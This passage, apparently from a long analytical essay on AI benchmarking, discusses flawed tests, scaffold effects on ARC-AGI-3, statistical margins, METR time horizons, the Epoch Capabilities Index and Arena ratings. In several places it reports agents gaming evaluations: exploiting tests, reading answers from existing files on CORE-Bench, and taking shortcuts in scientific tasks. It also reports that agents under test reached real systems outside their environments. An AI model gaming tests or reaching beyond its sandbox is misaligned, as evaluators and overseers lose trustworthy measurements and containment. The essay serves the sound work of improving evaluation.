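**Inaccurate tests.** OpenAI's audits of coding tests found that some rejected correct solutions and others accepted wrong ones. A basic safeguard is to run every test on a correct solution, which should pass, and on a dummy solution, which should fail. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, does both. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. An AI agent with access to the original code wrote the tests.

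Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that, despite these checks, problems remained, including duplicate tests, poor environments, unfair requirements and tests that agents could exploit. Vetto has an interest in finding faults because it offers its own set of 50 tasks as a replacement.

But such problems could get past both checks. A test that demands an undocumented detail gets through because the original program passes it, and a test that checks far too little gets through because a dummy program fails it. Duplicate tests also get through. If 30 of 100 tests check the same help message, an agent that copies it correctly earns 30% of the partial credit. Duplicates don't affect ProgramBench's stricter score, the share of tasks on which the agent passes every test.

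Programs can score well on interactive benchmarks by taking shortcuts, and the clearest case is on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation published a program that scores 100% on the benchmark's 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program can't learn a game, so the Foundation keeps all public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

This is a reason for caution about other high scores on those games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presented Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests it against past moves and uses it to plan. That is a plausible way to play well, and very different from replaying moves. But the team also used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the total.

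Agents can find shortcuts in scientific tasks too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a new test of machine-learning research and describes a pilot study that exposed several shortcuts. In response, the test's designers withheld the final test data from the agent, had a separate agent compute the score with standard code, and had another agent inspect every run for attempts to game the evaluation. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a human baseline.

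Internet access makes it easier for agents to take shortcuts. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public, the same problem that inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro. But people use the internet at work, so a test without it is less realistic. In 2026, agents being tested also reached real systems outside the test environment, so designers have to weigh realism against containment.

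**Broken environments.** An agent may fail a task because its container lacks a file or runs out of memory, and the results don't distinguish this from a lack of ability. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers corrected the instructions, environments or tests of 19 tasks, about a quarter of the tasks in the previous version. They also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, and frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time.

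An environment can also break after its release. One task in the first Terminal-Bench involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so the same agent could pass one month and fail the next. The designers dropped the task from version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. An environment with no connection to outside services avoids this problem.

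### The effect of the scaffold

A model can't act in an environment without a scaffold, so every result measures the model and scaffold together. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal instructions and carries forward only what the model writes down.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with this scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to lost memory. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old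 material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its private games, at several levels of reasoning effort. The provider scaffold in the table is the one that keeps the model's reasoning. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider scaffold |
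|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider scaffold even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. Constantin also corrects the widely shared post-launch comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

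A scaffold may also suit some games and not others. The Foundation had researchers build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The provider scaffold contains no strategies for the games, so this concern doesn't apply to it. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Whether such a result would carry over to other work depends on how general the system is.

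By December, the choice of scaffold determined whether the test was saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon with the provider scaffold. With the standard scaffold, the same models scored 70.3% and 49.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The standard scaffold still separates models, but it partly measures how well they perform without a memory that customers normally get. Although the provider scaffold is closer to normal use, it leaves almost no room for higher scores. The Foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

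Leaderboards can hide scaffold effects. Developers submit many combinations of model and scaffold to Terminal-Bench, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists only the best combination for each model. A model tried in ten scaffolds therefore has an advantage over a model tried in only one, because it has ten chances at a lucky result.

### Limits on time, tokens and actions

Limits on time and output length can affect scores as much as scaffolds do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum output length. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer output, so some of its failures may reflect the output limit rather than its ability.

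ARC-AGI-3 stops an agent once it has taken five times the median human number of actions on a level. The Foundation argues that the limit makes almost no difference, because such a slow agent could score at most 4% on that level anyway. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent that is stopped also loses the later levels, which carry more weight. In the five-level game from earlier, an agent that took 51 actions to work out the first level and then matched the human baseline on the rest would score about 94% without the limit and 0% with it. This case is extreme, but an agent that learns is likely to start slowly and then play well.

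### Why repeated runs don't make up for few tasks

Agent tests tend to have few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 66, and the private ARC-AGI-3 set has 55 games. With 66 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/66), or 6.2 points, so the 95% margin is about ±12 points. If two models both score around 50%, their scores must differ by about 17 points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them.

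Evaluators often repeat each task. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs Terminal-Bench three times. But repeats reduce only prediction noise, not the data noise that comes from the choice of tasks. For n tasks and R runs of each, the standard error is

SE = √[(V + W/R)/n]

V is the variance of the success rate across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a task. The table shows the 95% margin for three models that all average 50% on 66 tasks.

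| Success rates on the tasks | One run | Three runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 12.1 points | 7.0 points | 0 points |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third half the time | 12.1 points | 10.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Half always solved, half never | 12.1 points | 12.1 points | 12.1 points |

Real models are probably closer to the lower rows, since every top system solved many of the same tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Adding tasks would reduce the margin in every case, but halving it takes four times as many, or 264.

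Published margins can give a false sense of precision. Snorkel AI reports Terminal-Bench scores with a margin that reflects only the variation between runs. For the model in the middle row, that margin would be about 4 points after three runs, while the full margin is 10.6 points. The smaller margin is right for readers who care only about these 66 tasks, but too small for those who want to know how well the model does command-line work in general.

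The same caution applies to the leaders on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard scaffold. With 55 games, an unpaired comparison could require a gap of up to 16 points to confirm a lead, depending on how much scores vary between games. Because both models played the same games, comparing their scores game by game might well confirm Fable's lead.

### The cost of runs and human baselines

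GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard scaffold cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Three such runs would cost about $78,000. Less reasoning made the test more expensive because Astra needed more actions, each of which required another call to the model. The medium reasoning setting cost almost twice as much as the maximum and scored 24 points lower.

A good result can cost far less than the official runs do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, using a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent recorded each game's confirmed rules and the ideas it had ruled out in files, so it could consult them after older moves had dropped out of its memory. The score isn't comparable with Astra's, because the contest uses its own games and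 Frieder built the system for it.

Human baselines also cost money. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 made the final set. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. If everyone came once, payments totaled roughly $56,000 to $83,000, excluding staff and the test center. That is about the cost of two or three Astra runs with the standard scaffold, and the Foundation can reuse the baseline for every new model.

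The projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth $144,000, so commissioning the human work again would cost about that much. Evaluators can reuse that work, but their labor is a recurring cost because each new agent produces up to 240 new results to judge.

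## Can progress be measured on a scale with no top?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Scores capped at 100% eventually leave no room to measure improvement, so some researchers use scales that have no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. The website Arena rates models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. In principle, these numbers can rise forever, but each depends on a pool of tasks or questions that can still become too easy.

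### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

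Agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores their work. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β × log₂(h/t)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The formula is an item response theory model that uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

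Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.7. Its chance of success on a 32-hour task is 33%. For an 80% chance, the left side must equal ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.7 = 1.98 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 4 hours long. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 10 minutes long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

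In March 2025 the leading models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long and followed a similar trend.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed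 results on the rest.

### How the task pool ran out

A time horizon can be any number of hours, but evaluators can measure it well only if the suite contains tasks of about that length. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

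In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explained why the interval was wide. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra called the benchmark nearly saturated.

Once a model usually succeeds on the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and the researchers have to extrapolate the curve to estimate it. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite all take 16 hours and β is 0.7.

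| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 37 hours |
| 80% | 63 hours |
| 90% | 141 hours |

With 19 such tasks, the standard error of an 80% success rate is about 9 points. The true rate could plausibly be 70% or 90%, and the horizons for those two rates differ by almost a factor of four. The horizon estimate also depends on the slope. If β were 0.5, the same 80% would imply a horizon of 109 hours instead of 63. Shorter tasks help estimate the slope, but nothing in the suite can confirm that the curve keeps its shape beyond the longest task.

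*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of METR's task suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could significantly raise a model's horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning jobs, which developers already train their models to do.

By April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

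### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills that matter for AI research. The new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The outlet reports that horizons on the earlier version of the plot doubled every four months, or eightfold per year. At the seven-month rate that Kwa and colleagues found, they would rise a little more than threefold a year.

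The update also includes tasks that a program can't score, and the results on these are weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original trend comes from tasks that a program can score, so applying it to choosing a research direction, for example, would extend it well beyond those tasks.

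The new tasks may soon be too easy. If horizons double every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they will pass 100 hours in early 2027. At METR's typical four human attempts per task, 20 tasks of 100 hours each would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, over three times what the whole original suite required.

METR can ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, which is much cheaper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR already relied on experts' estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks. But relying on estimates makes the unit of the scale less certain in the range where the best models score.

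In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human task times matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

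There may also be a limit to how long a single task can be. METR requires its tasks to be units of work that no one could trivially split up, so 1,000 one-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra doubts that many month-long software projects meet this requirement, because teams can divide them into pieces and work in parallel. If few do, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size by handing out parts to other agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a project well requires an understanding of the whole. But it could work for many projects, and the difference between a 200-hour and a 2,000-hour horizon would then mean little. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

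### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires a special set of timed tasks. Epoch AI instead uses existing benchmark results, including results from saturated tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch's index, the ECI, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

Gregory Lewis gives the formula in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026):

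score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is large when a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score on the benchmark. A fitting program searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the observed scores.

Because some models have scores on more than one benchmark, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and we set the difficulty of the easier one to 0.

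| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model B's 88% on the easier benchmark puts its capability at 2. It scored 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark must be one unit above B, at 3. Model C's 73% on the harder benchmark puts it one unit above that benchmark, at 4. C is therefore three units ahead of A, which would have scored about 12% on the harder benchmark. B is the only link between the two benchmarks, so an inflated score for B on either one would distort the comparison. The real index has many such links.

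The scale's units and zero point are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Epoch AI also adjusts scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. A model tested in many settings therefore has more chances at a lucky score, as on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard.

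The ECI has no top, but it still needs unsaturated tests. If α is 1, the gap between 98% and 99%, which is five problems on MATH-500, counts as 0.7 units, the same as the gap between 50% and 67%. Faulty items, by contrast, hide real gaps. SWE-bench Verified has a noise ceiling of about 84%, so a system that solved every sound task would appear only 1.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and so would any stronger system. Other benchmarks in the index can correct such errors, as long as designers keep adding harder ones.

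### Arena and pairwise ratings

On Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, a person types any prompt, sees two models' answers side by side, and chooses the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the site hides the models' names while the person chooses. There is no answer key, and the questions keep changing because people write their own.

The votes become ratings through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, s. The chance that people prefer model A to model B is

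P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

If model A is twice as strong as model B, people will prefer A two times out of three. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, doubling a model's strength adds 120 points, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

A better model can always get a higher rating by beating the current leader, so these ratings have no ceiling either. But they can separate two models only if people notice a difference. If both answer a simple question well, the vote will depend on taste or chance. Lewis describes a similar problem in computer chess, where the best programs draw so often that tournaments have to start from unbalanced positions.

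Ratings can also mislead if developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private variants on the real site and found that picking the highest score could give an advantage even when the models were identical.

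With normal numbers of votes, most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between model variants rather than from luck. After 3,000 votes against an equally good opponent, a model's rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of ten identical variants would typically be rated about 10 points too high. For luck to produce a 100-point gain, each rating would have to be based on only about 30 votes.

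Fresh votes after release would soon remove the part of the advantage due to luck, but not the part that exists because people on Arena really do prefer the chosen variant. In that case the rating accurately measures what Arena's users like, but it's a poor basis for comparison with a model whose developer could test only one version. Developers have always chosen between versions before a release, so the fairest remedy is to give all of them the same number of private tests and publish every result.

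### Adaptive testing

Evaluators can also get more from a pool of items by choosing them separately for each model. In item response theory, an item reveals most about a model that has a 50% chance of solving it. An adaptive test starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the unused item that would reveal most at that level, moving to a harder item after a correct answer or an easier one after a wrong answer.

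In the simplest version of the theory, the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1/√[Σ p(1 − p)]

where the sum covers all the items the model has answered. With 100 items at a 50% success rate, the standard error is 0.20 logits. With 100 items at 95%, it is 0.46, and the test would need about 526 such items to reach 0.20. An adaptive test can therefore be much shorter than a fixed one that is too easy.

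*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to language models, focusing on tracking a model during training. A model's ability changes greatly over that period, so a fixed set of items will be too hard early on, too easy later, or both. The paper reports that its method improves benchmarking in several respects, and argues that fixed benchmarks forgo much of the benefit of item response theory.

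They also identify the program's main limit. It estimates how difficult items are from the results of earlier models. If none of those models solved a group of items, its estimates show only that all of them are very hard. A new, stronger model will quickly reach that group, and the program then cannot select the best items for testing that model. They therefore recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from new models.

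Adaptive testing can't create hard items that the pool lacks. On SWE-bench Verified, it would skip the 285 tasks that all of the top ten systems solved. That would save money but wouldn't separate closely ranked systems. Adaptive testing also gives two models different items, so evaluators lose the benefit of paired comparisons.

### Does each step on the scale mean the same?

If the pool never ran out, we would know which model was better. But Lewis argues that we still couldn't say by how much, because no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each step represents an equal amount of whatever we want to measure. Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as one from 2°C to 3°C. We would need such a scale for AI capability to say that progress has doubled in speed.

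Progress on the ECI looks fairly linear, while time horizons plotted in hours curve sharply upward. Lewis says the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If equal numbers of hours were equal amounts of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Hardly anyone believes that, but it is also unclear why each doubling should be an equal amount of capability.

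An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The best model's horizon is 2 hours at first, 4 hours after six months and 16 hours after a year.

| Scale | Gain in first six months | Gain in next six months | Apparent change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2 | 12 | Six times as fast |
| Doublings | 1 | 2 | Twice as fast |
| Doublings, with those above 4 hours counting half | 1 | 1 | No change |

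All three scales put the models in the same order, so no ranking could show which is right.

The ECI gets its intervals from the formula that links capability to scores. It treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 73% to 88%, and it assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis points out other curves can fit the data about as well. Using a different curve wouldn't change the overall results much, since the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But a ranking is a poor measure of speed, because a company could make progress look faster by releasing many small upgrades instead of one large one.

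Lewis considers the choice of benchmarks a bigger problem. Designers write tests that distinguish among current models and those expected soon. If new benchmarks came to cover narrower or wider ranges of ability, steady progress could look like a change of speed. The fitting method can separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks only if the assumption about the curves is right.

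### Evidence that the units are uneven

Nguyen and Fithian tested the equivalent assumption for time horizons. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. For most task lengths, each doubling added a similar amount of difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's.

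This is good evidence that at least one part of the scale has uneven steps. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors passed through the flat region before reaching 50 minutes in early 2025. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could therefore be an artifact of the scale. The flat region can't explain any speed-up in 2026, when the leading models were far above 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian's data come from the older tasks, so they don't show whether the scale is even for the much longer tasks METR has since added.

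This question affects a widely discussed claim that AI capabilities are advancing faster. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and cites Anthropic's progress on the ECI. If one ECI point now represents half as much capability as it used to, capability growth has not accelerated, while if a point represents more than it used to, the acceleration is larger than it looks.

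Agreement between different measures would make an artifact less likely. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, but those metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can train models intensively. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, though it had too little early data to rule it out. Lewis adds that the ECI and time horizons could share an artifact, because designers choose the tests behind both with the same generation of models in mind.

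### Do hours give the scale a meaning?

The best reply to Lewis is that a time horizon can measure human labor rather than capability in the abstract. In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. An hour of work is a real unit with a price. On this view, "horizons are doubling twice as fast" is a statement about the length of tasks, and it's true whether or not anyone can define equal steps of intelligence.

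Measuring progress by time horizon works only if an hour of METR's tasks is comparable to an hour of other work, and the evidence for that is poor. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same issues in its code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

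Differences in human experience could explain much of that gap. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own staff would take, and outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. A constant gap wouldn't affect doubling times. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. This covers only four months and one company, and the forecasts he used were not direct measurements. Still, it suggests that the doubling time may apply only to tidy tasks that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found no such slowdown on the messier half of their original tasks, though a program could score all of those too.

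### Do the forecasts come true?

Another defense of these scales is that they can be used to predict future progress. A horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 would have grown to about two and a half hours by February 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, the long-run trend, and to nearly six hours if it had doubled every four months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The long-run projection fell below that interval, and the faster one was only just inside it.

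Forecasts made in advance are better evidence than trends chosen afterward, when it is easy to pick the right one. In January 2026 Cotra largely extended the past trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as a plausible range. By March, less than two months later, the result for Opus 4.6 had made that look much too low, and Cotra guessed over 100 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide for that one result to show how far off the first forecast was.

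This record justifies using the trend for rough plans about when models might handle a given kind of task, as long as the plans allow for models getting there early. But even a perfect record wouldn't answer Lewis. Anyone could convert a forecast in hours into ECI points, or any other scale that keeps the models in the same order, and it would come true on the same date. A correct forecast therefore supports claims about when models will reach a certain level, but not claims that the steps between levels are equal. Readers need to know the unit behind a claim such as "progress has doubled in speed". The claim has some support if the unit is doublings of task length on METR's software tasks, but nobody yet has a scale for checking it if it refers to capability in general.

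## Should results be reported as one number or many?

Time horizons, the ECI and Arena ratings each describe a model with one number, as accuracy does on an ordinary test. This makes models easy to rank, but two models with the same score can differ in cost, consistency and which kinds of tasks they fail.

In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an early attempt to report more than one number. It reported accuracy alongside the calibration of a model's confidence, robustness (whether typos and similar changes alter its answers), fairness (for example, whether it does worse on some dialects) and efficiency.

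### CORE-Bench after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives the most detailed recent argument for reporting several measures instead of one. It studies CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent must get the code running with only a README for guidance, then answer questions about the results.

Once agents scored close to the ceiling, the researchers used a language model to search the agents' logs and checked many of them by hand. Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 allowed shortcuts. In some, the agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. The corrected version 1.1 has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

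Accuracy stayed saturated, with one agent solving all 39 tasks and five others missing only one. Their costs still differed clearly. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same 97.4% as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort but cost about 60% less.

The choice of scaffold mattered even more. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the outcome differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. CORE-Agent often led models to compute the wrong quantity, while OpenCode runs more often got stuck installing software or ran out of time.

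The evidence on reliability is weaker. When five agents were each run five more times, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is almost inevitable when scores are near the maximum, because an agent that averages 97% has few failures and so little room to be inconsistent. A measure such as pass^k adds more information when average scores are lower.

The agents succeeded in 93% of these runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at telling successes from failures, so it would not help someone decide which results to double-check. Accuracy scores don't show this weakness, though knowing about it is of little use for choosing between agents that all have it.

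### New fields and human helpers

The researchers also built 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, to see whether high scores carried over to other fields. The same 12 agents averaged 94% on version 1.1 and 91% on the new tasks, so most of the ability carried over.

The study's claim that the top five agents were statistically tied on the new tasks means much less, because it relies on the √n formula from Akhtar and colleagues. With 19 tasks, that formula would make a perfect agent statistically indistinguishable from one scoring 54%. With the usual standard error, an agent would have to score at least about 84% to be indistinguishable from a perfect one.

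Finally, they measured how much an agent helps a person. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, they worked with GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio may be higher, because five unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and no assisted session did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person had started it.

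The trial is small, and its participants were study authors who knew when they had help. It also measured speed without checking whether the reproduced results were correct. A twofold speed-up is plausible for work of this kind, but the trial tested only one agent, and ranking agents by how much they help would take a similar set of sessions for each one.

### Demand profiles

Reporting can also separate the abilities that a test mixes together. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADeLe, a method first released in 2025. ADeLe rates each test item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the item is. GPT-4o applied a written rubric for each scale to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with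 the consensus of five people.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group items by their level on that scale and leave out any item whose level on another scale is higher. As in item response theory, the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Averaging a model's scores on several "reasoning" benchmarks can hide why the scores differ. For example, a small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model solved 90.5% of that test. It solved only 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level test where demands reach 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, yet the model scored slightly lower on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA also requires scientific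 knowledge.

The ratings can also predict success on single items. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate the model's chance of solving an item from the item's ratings. They scored each program by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does giving every item the model's average accuracy as its estimate.

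The program scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones (0.79), but its score dropped much further on new benchmarks. Demand ratings therefore help most on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs a prediction.

The researchers say their scales can't saturate because they have no upper limit. But the battery can still run out of hard enough items, as METR ran out of long tasks. It has few good items at level 5 or above, and the models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so profiling today's frontier models would require harder items. The scales also don't yet cover images or robotics.

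### Does one factor explain most scores?

The case for one number is that models good at one thing tend to be good at everything else. Factor analysis measures how far this holds. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and looks for a single underlying factor that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component accounts for a share of

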